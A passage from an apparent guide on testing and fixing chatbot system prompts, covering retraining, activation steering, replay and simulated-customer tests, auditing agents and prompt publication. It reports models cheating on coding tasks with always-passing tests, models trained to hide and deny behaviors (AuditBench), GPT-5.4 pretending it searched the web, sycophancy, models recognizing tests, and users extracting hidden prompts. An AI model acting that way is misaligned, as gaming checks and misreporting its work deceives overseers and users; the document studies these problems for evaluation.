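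On July 15, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's guess. The company said that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also identified itself as Grok 4, made by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company.

The prompt may still have contributed. It opened with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", which gave the model the first step of that reasoning, and the application gave it the search tools. xAI could test whether that line mattered by deleting it and asking the same questions. If the searches stopped, the line was necessary, even though it doesn't mention Musk's opinions. If they continued, the model had probably already learned who made it during training.

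Like OpenAI, xAI used the prompt as a stopgap. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that by July 13 the company had added a comment to the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later, xAI announced the new instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

### Using a prompt to suppress a trained habit

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI discovered why its models mentioned goblins so often. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The ban also covers all other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

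OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. It copies the instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and launches the same model with the remaining instructions. Anyone with Codex can run the first half of the basic test by giving both versions the same tasks many times and counting the mentions of creatures. The counts would show how well the ban works, but not where the habit came from. OpenAI needed the training data to find that out.

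How well a prompt can suppress a trained habit varies widely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them without a system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse them lowered the rate to 26%, whereas the untrained model accepted none. In another experiment, the model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own test that always passed. A prompt that forbade cheating had no visible benefit, since the model cheated in 54% of its answers under that prompt and 50% under the one used in training.

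Telling a model not to mention something can also distort the rest of what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave seven models a secret word and asked them to write something without revealing it. One model with the secret "violin" avoided the word but described a slender stringed instrument of amber wood. When the researchers told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the secret, most of them overcorrected. They avoided subjects they would ordinarily have mentioned, so someone guessing the secret from the text did worse than chance. The instructions had no measurable effect on Claude Opus.

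The effect appeared in open-ended writing but disappeared in short jokes, so it may be weak in a coding tool. Still, the goblin ban may leave a programmer building a fantasy game with fewer trolls than the game needs, despite the exception for relevant creatures. Tests of the ban should include requests where creatures are relevant, as well as counting unwanted goblins.

### Retraining

OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered training examples that contained creature words. Such a filter needs care because not every use of a creature word is a verbal habit, and most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

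OpenAI also used training to reduce flattery in GPT-5, scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI writes that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than changes in training.

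The figures fit that statement but don't prove it. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides the new reward, and OpenAI doesn't report how much a good prompt would have reduced GPT-4o's score. The test may also resemble the scoring used in training, so the model could have learned what the scorer rewards. The measurements on real conversations are somewhat more reassuring.

Retraining changes the model for everyone who uses it, which is an advantage if the fault is universal and a danger if the new training has side effects of its own. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to contain such effects. While a model learns a habit under one prompt, their method penalizes any change in its predictions without a system prompt. For each position in a reply, the penalty is

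Σ p₀(w) · log [p₀(w) / p(w)]

where p₀(w) is the probability that the original model gives to token w and p(w) is the probability in the model being trained. The sum covers all possible tokens and is zero if no probability has changed. Suppose the original model gave "goblin" a probability of 0.1%. If training raises that to 1% and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion, the penalty is below 0.01, but if training raises it to 50%, the penalty is about 0.69.

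With this penalty, Llama mentioned goblins in 64% of replies under the training prompt and 6% under other prompts, compared with 50% under other prompts without the penalty. In the experiment with programming problems, a similar penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept most of the improvement in correct answers. These results come from small models, and the method requires someone to decide in advance which behavior to preserve. The penalty will also preserve any faults already present in the default behavior.

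### Activation steering

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. As the model runs, a program adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations at one or more layers. To find these numbers for conciseness, a researcher can run the model on prompts that call for concise answers and on prompts that call for long ones, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The result is a direction v, and the program changes each token's activations h to

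h′ = h + α · n · v

Here n adjusts for the usual size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes toward longer answers. The strength is easy to adjust, but the method needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior changes others. They defined 67 behaviors, such as conciseness, refusal and showing initiative, and tested three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. In each model, about 50 behaviors responded reliably to steering. The researchers steered each of these at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and another model scored every reply for all 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4.

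Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 other behaviors for each one steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

Many of these effects overlap. A model that explains more will probably also score higher for thoroughness, so counting the effects separately exaggerates the number of distinct problems. Ong and colleagues found that a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation, but about half of the significant effects remained after they removed it. The scores also depend on the model that judged the replies. A second model largely agreed with it, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 behaviors checked.

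Side effects can also have opposite signs depending on which behavior is steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made replies admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. This happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behavior affected the other. A common safety check is to compare the directions of two behaviors and assume that steering one won't affect the other if the directions are dissimilar. The result is the same whichever behavior is steered, so the check can't predict these opposite effects. In this study, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

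Ong and colleagues developed a better way to forecast side effects, using only unsteered replies. From these replies they learned how a change at the steered layer usually affects a later layer, and which activations in that later layer indicate each behavior. They combined the two to predict whether steering one behavior would raise or lower another. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Testers can use it to decide where to look first, but it can't replace measuring the effects, because roughly a quarter of those predictions were wrong.

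The study did not test prompts, so it can't show that steering has more side effects than they do. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to make replies express a given concept. No form of activation steering had a stronger effect than the better prompting method without also causing more side effects, averaged over 11 measures of fluency, ability, safety and reliability. The smaller model's results include these changes, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

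| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The row for ordinary fine-tuning covers only 13 concepts, while the other rows cover 50. The last row shows the same basic method that Ong and colleagues used. It did worst by a wide margin, with a small gain and the largest loss of fluency.

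Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a reason in *Steer Like the LLM*. A prompt strongly affects how the model processes some tokens and barely affects others, and common steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. If a shop wants its chatbot to sound warm, a prompt might change the greeting but not the stated capacity of a kettle, while steering at a constant strength acts on both. Their method, the fourth in the table, learns to vary the strength from token to token. The comparison also depends on how specific the requested behavior is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting on the broadest traits but fell well behind as the behavior became more specific.

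Prompts work well in these comparisons but poorly against the cheating habit, probably because models in the comparisons had to add something they already knew how to do, while the cheating model had to stop doing something that training had rewarded. A study of adding a concept therefore doesn't show which method would best remove goblins.

### Choosing where to fix a fault

| Fix | Speed | Reach | Main risk |
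|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Minutes | Products that use that prompt | The habit persists, or the new line applies too widely |
| Restore an earlier model | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone using the faulty version | Losing the update's improvements |
| Retrain | Usually much longer, and too late for models already in training | Everyone who uses the new model | New habits that spread to other conversations |
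| Activation steering | Quick once someone has found and tested a direction | Wherever the program applies it | Changes in many other behaviors |

If a test shows that a line in the prompt is responsible, the developer should remove or narrow that line, because adding another to counteract it leaves two instructions that can conflict. If training is responsible, the choice depends on how much harm the fault does while it lasts. A minor quirk, such as a few mentions of goblins, can wait for the next model. Flattery that encourages someone's impulsive decisions needs a faster fix, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to edit the prompt on Sunday night and still replace the model on Monday.

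A prompt edit also affects only the products that use that prompt. The Codex ban doesn't help a company that uses GPT-5.5 with its own system prompt. The shop, for example, would have to notice that its kettle advice mentions goblins and write its own ban, or wait for OpenAI to release a better model.

Once that model arrives, the shop's ban may be unnecessary and could still cause trouble, such as when a customer wants a kettle with a frog on it. The shop should record which model the ban was written for and test the new model with and without the ban. If goblins are rare either way, the shop can delete it.

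## Testing a prompt change before and after release

The shop's chatbot recommended burn cream for a scalded hand because of the line "Recommend only products that we sell". The shop could change this to "When a customer is choosing what to buy, recommend only products that we sell". The new condition should let the chatbot recommend cold running water, but it could also weaken the rule where the shop still wants it. If a customer asks how to descale a kettle, the model may not treat this as a purchase and may name a rival's descaler.

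### The record and the review

The shop saves both prompts as numbered versions, along with the model's version, the settings, the author and the reason for the edit. A second person reads and approves the edit. Before testing, the author writes down which conversations the edit should change, which it should leave alone, and what result would stop the release. Someone who chooses the measure after the test can nearly always find one that improved.

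*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, recommends treating every prompt change like a code change, with its own evaluation before release. If the shop also wants to switch to a new model, the guide advises testing that model with the old prompt before adding the edit.

### Running both versions on the same conversations

The shop next runs the old and new prompts on the same conversations, which it can get from three sources. The first is a fixed set that it reuses for every edit. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact set of core tasks and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt template or the underlying documents change. The shop checks the replies for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, because the exact wording will differ anyway. The conversation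 about the scalded hand belongs in this set, though a fixed set covers only problems that somebody already knows about.

The second source is past conversations. The shop removes names and other identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the customer's messages, and generates the next reply under each prompt. OpenAI uses this method to test new models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, replaying ordinary conversations had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, OpenAI could compare replay with a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Replay predicted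 the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the chosen prompts.

The predicted rates were less dependable. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real product. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

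A replay may also make a new instruction about tone look weaker than it would in a conversation that began with it, because the chatbot's earlier replies came from the old prompt and influence the next one. The replay has no customer messages after the new reply, so the shop can't see how people respond to it.

Simulated customers, the third source, do respond. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the bank Nubank tests its support chatbots on customers played by a language model, with invented results for every tool the chatbot calls. Each new version needs to meet a criterion set in advance before real customers try it. One criterion was how often the chatbot handed a customer to human staff unnecessarily:

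| Version | Unnecessary transfers |
|---|---|
| 1: starting point | 22.4% |
| 2: version 1 with its prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 3: version 1 with a different software design | 28.8% |
| 4: version 3 with its prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 5: version 1's design, with a prompt revised using simulated examples | 16.0% |

Both manual revisions made the chatbot worse, and Nubank learned this without exposing customers to them. The percentages are consistent with 250 conversations per version, the number Nubank used for an earlier chatbot. If that is right, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between versions 1 and 2 about 0.4% of the time, and a gap as large as version 5's improvement about 7% of the time, so the evidence that version 2 was worse is stronger than the evidence that version 5 was better. Version 5 later did well in a live trial,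 but the trial compared it with an older chatbot that had fewer abilities, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, compared with 22% of simulated ones. When Nubank compared four versions of the earlier chatbot, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulation is therefore accurate enough to reject a bad edit, but not to choose between two similar ones.

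### How many replies a test needs

Suppose 2% of replies under the old prompt wrongly name a rival's product, and the shop wants to know if the new prompt raises this to 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). With p₁ and p₂ as the two failure rates, the number of replies needed for each version is approximately

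n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or about 3,800 replies per version. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small changes are expensive to detect:

| Rise in failures | Replies per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | about 370 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
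| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% to 2.5% | about 13,800 |

The formula assumes that the two sets of replies are independent. Testing both versions on the same conversations can reduce the number needed, because some conversations are hard under either prompt. Suppose 1.5% of conversations fail under both prompts, 0.5% only under the old one and 1.5% only under the new one. The failure rates are still 2% and 3%, but only conversations that fail under exactly one prompt help to tell the versions apart. In this case, a test of about 1,600 conversations is enough. Generating ten replies to each of 380 conversations is a poor substitute for using 3,800 different ones, since replies to the same message tend to fail together.

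Rare faults need a different approach because, as with the rare accidents in Claude Code, a small test will probably miss them. If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it, yet the fault would appear about 1,000 times in 10 million replies to real customers. The shop would need to test about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

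They suggest sampling more of the conversations where failure is likely, then correcting for this when estimating the overall rate. If one customer in 2,000 reports an injury, a random sample of 3,800 conversations will include about two injuries, too few to test the shop's edit. The shop should instead collect or write several hundred injury conversations and test them separately. If 4% of those replies omit the cold water, the overall failure rate is 4% of 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 50,000. This works only if the shop already suspects where the fault is.

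Testing groups separately also prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a change, counts a test as failed if performance falls below a threshold in at least one group of related cases. It mentions the previous version's score as one possible threshold, but applied literally, that would block almost every edit. Even if an edit changes nothing, chance will lower the score in each group about half the time, so with 20 groups at least one score will almost certainly fall. A 5% significance test for each group still leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The shop can use a stricter significance level for each group or retest any failing group on fresh conversations.

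### Scoring the replies

A program can check whether a reply names a product that isn't in the catalogue, but checking whether the first-aid advice is sound requires judgment. The shop's staff don't want to read 7,600 replies. For this kind of check, most companies use a model grader, a language model that receives a reply with a scoring instruction and returns a verdict.

Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad replies but also flags 5% of good ones. If the true failure rates are 2% and 3%, it will flag about 6.7% and 7.6% of replies. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.85, and the false flags add noise, so the shop needs about 14,400 replies per version instead of 3,800.

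Grading more replies doesn't help if the grader's error rate differs between versions. If the new prompt produces longer replies, and the grader wrongly flags 6% of long replies but 5% of short ones, the measured failure rate will rise by about a percentage point even if the replies are no worse. The shop should have people score a few hundred replies from both versions, without knowing which prompt produced them, and use those scores to compare the grader's error rates on the two versions.

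People disagree with each other too, so the grader can't be expected to match them perfectly. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), two people and a model judged 60 descriptions of a chatbot's behavior. The people agreed with each other on 77% of them, and the model agreed with one person on 83% and with the other on 77%. So a narrower question such as "Does the reply mention cold running water?" usually works better than "Is this reply safe?"

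### Finding out what each line does

If the new version does worse, the shop can look for the responsible line by removing one line at a time (ablation), as Anthropic did with Claude Code's word limits.

Removing one line at a time from a ten-line prompt creates ten versions to compare with the complete prompt, which takes 41,800 replies at 3,800 per version. But single removals can miss lines that overlap or interact. If two lines both tell the chatbot to be cheerful, removing either one may change nothing, and the shop could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing all 1,024 combinations of present and absent lines would take about 3.9 million replies. Testing every pair is more practical, since ten lines form only 45 pairs.

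Another design removes each line with a probability of one half, separately for every reply. With 7,600 replies, each of the ten lines will be present for about 3,800 and absent for the rest, so the shop can measure the effects of all ten lines from the same replies. But a typical prompt in this test lacks half its lines, and a line may behave differently there than in the complete prompt. The shop can use the random design to find suspicious lines, then test removing them from the complete prompt, singly and together.

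### Looking for effects nobody thought to test

All these tests begin with a question, such as whether the chatbot names rivals' products. Nobody would think to ask if the new line also makes the chatbot less willing to explain a refund. Pope and colleagues developed a procedure that compares two versions and proposes the questions itself:

1. Sort a large collection of test messages into contexts, groups of messages on similar subjects.
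2. Generate replies to every message from both versions.
3. For each context, show a language model about 20 replies from each version and ask it to describe how they differ. The description is a hypothesis.
4. Give a second model the hypothesis and one reply to a message that the first model did not see. Without knowing which version wrote the reply, the second model rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits each version's description. Repeat this for many replies.
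5. Keep the hypothesis only if the ratings separate the two versions better than chance would, after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested.

The fourth step matters because a language model asked to describe a difference between two sets of replies will describe one even if the sets are alike. An invented difference should not help anyone tell where new replies came from.

The last step uses false-discovery control. Suppose the shop has 40 contexts and so 40 hypotheses. If it accepted every hypothesis with a p-value below 5%, about two would pass by chance even if the edit had changed nothing. The procedure instead ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with

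(i / 40) · 5%

The limit is 0.125% for the smallest p-value and 1.25% for the tenth. The shop finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should then be false.

Pope and colleagues tested the procedure on differences they created with a prompt. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model given an added instruction to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They ran the procedure four times for each of 36 such personas, looking for the persona in 35 contexts about other traits.

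They used AUC to measure how well each hypothesis separated the versions. AUC is the probability that a random reply from one version gets a higher rating than a random reply from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.94 within the context that had produced the hypothesis and 0.88 in other contexts, so most of the differences held across them. In every run, a judge model matched at least one hypothesis to the planted persona.

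Recovery in every run is less impressive than it sounds, because a run needed only one match among 35 contexts. If the judge had wrongly accepted just 5% of hypotheses, 83% of runs would have had at least one false match. The average share of contexts that recovered the persona is more informative. It was 65%, ranging from 88% for a persona that wanted to influence the world to 10% for one opposed to LGBTQ rights, which the model seldom expressed even when told to.

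Testing with a planted persona also does not prove that the procedure would find the effects of a subtle edit. The instruction gave the model a different identity, and the test messages asked whether it would make various statements, so the persona could show in almost every reply. The shop's edit might affect only 5% of the replies in a context. Even if those replies were unmistakable and the rest were unchanged, the AUC would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525. With 400 ratings per hypothesis, the most that Pope and colleagues used, an AUC has to reach about 0.6 to pass their strictest limit. By their formula, detecting 0.525 reliably at that limit would take about 9,500 ratings.

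Their tests on real changes to models are closer to the shop's problem. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after a fact-editing method changed ten individual facts. One edit changed a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. The edits altered the model's weights rather than a prompt, but the procedure detected drift that nobody had planned.

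The choice of messages determines what the procedure can find. When Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter, messages about personality produced no confirmed differences, while unfinished sentences about people and groups produced ten on average. The shop should therefore use its customers' real messages, including the unusual ones. The procedure costs about nine cents per hypothesis, plus the cost of generating the replies. The shop still has to decide whether each confirmed difference matters and measure how often it occurs.

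### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that tests another model by holding conversations with it. Anthropic released one such system, Petri, in October 2025. Its auditor model reads a short scenario description, plays the user, invents the results of any tools, and tries to elicit a particular behavior. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make scenarios more realistic. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, an evaluations nonprofit, and connected it to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behavior in depth.

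The shop could write a scenario in which a customer with a burn is also shopping for a kettle, and have the auditor play it out in dozens of ways. This is a good way to find failures, but the scores don't measure how often the chatbot fails with real customers, and they depend heavily on how the tester sets up the auditor.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning cheating by a model to complete an impossible programming task. They tested four pairs of auditor and target, with 20 runs per condition and a scale from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor transcripts of the target's behavior on a related test, the average score rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, although the targets had not changed. Giving the auditor a summary of the related test instead of the transcripts produced most of the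 rise, so the auditor had probably learned more from the description of the cheating than from the examples.

Giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate had the opposite effect on the two pairs that had cheated noticeably without it, lowering their scores from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. For two other behaviors, neither kind of material had a consistent effect. A developer comparing two prompts should therefore use the same auditor, auditor instructions and judge for both. Even then, a small difference in scores could depend on the setup, so the comparison is worth repeating with a different setup.

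A clean audit is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Giving the agent summaries of Petri audits lowered it to 30.9%, partly because Petri's standard scenarios at the time mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage.

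Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, and the shop has an easier task because it knows which line it changed. But the results are a reason to write scenarios for the particular edit instead of relying on a standard set.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, and OpenAI notes that such awareness has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. If the shop's chatbot is more careful in tests, both prompts may seem safe, and a difference between them will appear only with real customers.

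Most tests are easy for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The signs were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Recognizing a test when asked doesn't show that the model was thinking about it while answering. In alignment evaluations, however, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Rates for replayed conversations were much closer to those for real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

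Replay is therefore the easiest remedy for a company that has past conversations. For auditing agents, Meridian Labs and the UK institute built Dish, an addition to Petri that runs the target inside its real product, with its usual system prompt and tools. This is especially important for testing prompts, because an auditor that invents its own system prompt isn't testing the developer's. Dish is designed for coding agents, so the shop would have to put its own prompt into its scenarios.

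The shop can also make its hand-written tests more realistic by copying how customers write. "I have sustained a burn from my kettle. What should I do?" looks more like a test than "ow boiled my hand lol, also is the steel one in stock". Realistic wording makes the model less likely to recognize a test, but the shop can't rule this out because the model's output may not show it.

### Gradual release, monitoring and reversal

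If the new prompt passes, the shop uses it for 5% of customers, chosen at random, and keeps the old one for the rest. Each customer gets the same version on every visit. The shop compares the two groups over the same days so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a sale or a faulty batch of kettles for an effect of the prompt.

If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, 500 will use the new prompt. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3% takes only about 2,400 conversations with the new prompt, or five days, because the group with the old prompt is so large. If failures do rise that much, there will be about 25 extra failures in that time, compared with 500 if the shop had switched everyone at once. The test would probably still miss a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 replies, since there is a 78% chance that 2,500 conversations with one reply each won't contain it.

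If the shop tests for a difference after each of the five days and acts on the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. That risk is tolerable for stopping a release, because a false alarm only delays the release. But the shop shouldn't use an early good result to widen the release ahead of schedule.

Monitoring continues after everyone has the new prompt. The shop can apply the same grader to a sample of real replies and compare the failure rate with the one it predicted. A large gap means its tests need work, even if the new rate is acceptable. OpenAI also looks for faults that nobody has defined, by using reasoning models to check conversations for signs that a reply didn't help, including subtle reactions from users who don't realize that anything is wrong. At the shop, one sign might be a customer who asks the same question three times. This method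 will miss customers who are pleased with bad advice, as most participants were with the slanted advisers in the trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues.

The shop should decide beforehand what will trigger a return to the old prompt, and who can order it at night or on a weekend. It also needs to restore everything that changed with the prompt, such as a tool description or the model version, or it will create a combination that nobody has tested. Ongoing conversations still contain replies written under the faulty prompt, so the shop may have to restart them. Afterwards, it should add the failed cases to its fixed test set so the next edit has to pass them too.

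### Who can stop a release

Automated scores, expert judgment and user trials can disagree. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update because the scores looked good and trial users liked it, although some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, so the good scores did not show that the testers were wrong. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch if qualitative signs point to problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some releases earlier and give direct feedback.

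The shop should stop a release when an automated score crosses a limit set in advance and the result holds on fresh conversations. For serious harm, it shouldn't wait for statistical significance. A single reply that tells a customer to put butter on a burn is reason enough to stop and investigate, even if the average score is good.

An expert should be able to stop a release by pointing to replies that could hurt someone or that have a problem no existing score would catch. For example, a nurse who reads 50 replies to injured customers may notice that they mention cold water only after three paragraphs of sympathy. The shop should then hold the edit, turn the concern into a test and run it on both versions. If the old prompt also fails, the edit isn't the cause, but the shop has found another fault to fix. An expert who feels uneasy but can't say why should get a short delay to read more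 replies, but shouldn't be able to block a release just because they prefer a different style.

A release should not go ahead if a user trial shows that customers are worse off, for example if they return more products or have to contact the shop again about the same problem. Poor ratings are also a good reason to pause. High ratings should not outweigh a failed safety test or an expert's specific objection, because customers rate what they notice, and they may enjoy flattery or never learn that a better product existed.

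If any of the three can stop a release, the shop will sometimes hold back a good edit. If each wrongly stops 5% of good edits, independently of the others, about 14% of good edits will be delayed. The delay matters little when the edit fixes a minor fault, but it can also harm customers when the old prompt is dangerous, as it is for a customer with a burn. The shop should then add a short first-aid instruction to the old prompt at once, test it on the injury conversations the same day, and put the rest of the edit through the full procedure.

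## Publishing and auditing system prompts

The shop can test its prompt because it has the text, but a customer, journalist or regulator who wants to check the chatbot depends on what the shop publishes. Most providers keep their own prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and the few that publish them leave parts out.

### Who publishes what

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024 and promised to add future changes (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). When Anthropic changes a model's prompt, it can add a dated entry to that model's page. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and counted three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 by November 2025.

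These pages are incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they contain one version of each current model's core prompt, and the company uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions it uses in other chats, including all chats with web search turned on. An earlier version of the page did not mention this, so readers could easily have mistaken the published text for the whole prompt. The published text also omits tool descriptions.

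xAI keeps the prompts for its Grok assistant and for the Grok bot on X in a public repository, which it opened after the unauthorized edit of May 2025. By November 2025 the repository also held the text that xAI places before other developers' prompts when they use Grok in their own products. Those developers benefit most from seeing it.

xAI's repository of Grok's prompts never contained the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, although the Future of Life Institute describes it as containing the prompts' full text. Willison criticized xAI for updating the repository by hand and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Automatic publication would have to copy the text that the model actually receives. According to xAI, the lines were old instructions introduced by a code update, so copying the file that staff thought was in use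 would have missed them.

OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex, its coding agent, so outsiders could read the ban on goblins and run the program without it. When the institute made its comparison, OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's prompt, and the institute also found no published prompts for Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Several of these companies let people download their models, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can write its system prompt, so the missing prompts are the ones the companies use in their own apps.

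### Comparing two versions

To compare two versions of a prompt, outsiders usually run a diff, a program that lists the lines removed and added. xAI's repository stores every published edit with its date, which let Neumann and colleagues trace three edits to Grok's prompt in one week. For Claude, a reader can copy two dated entries into a diff program.

A diff shows every change in wording but not how much each change matters. If the shop moves ten paragraphs, the diff is long even though the instructions are the same. Deleting the word "not" from a line about refunds produces a one-line diff but can reverse the instruction.

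When a company doesn't publish its chatbot's system prompt, users often get the chatbot to reveal it, then post the result online. If an extracted text largely matches a published one, both are probably genuine. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the texts may come from different days, products, or chats with different features turned on.

### Federal purchasing in the United States

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies should buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

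A vendor can show that it is open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, or it can use specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

The order's first example of bias is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which closely resembles the 2024 complaints about Gemini. The order attributes these changes to training. Google has not made clear whether training was the cause, but if it was, reading Gemini's system prompt would not have revealed it.

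The White House budget office followed with instructions to agencies on December 11, 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request four things from vendors of language models:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores
- guides that help people use the model properly
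- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

An agency does not have to request the system prompt, but may do so if it decides it needs more information. It can ask for the original provider's prompt, customizable instructions that go on top of it, and any prompt that a reseller adds. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's tests for bias.

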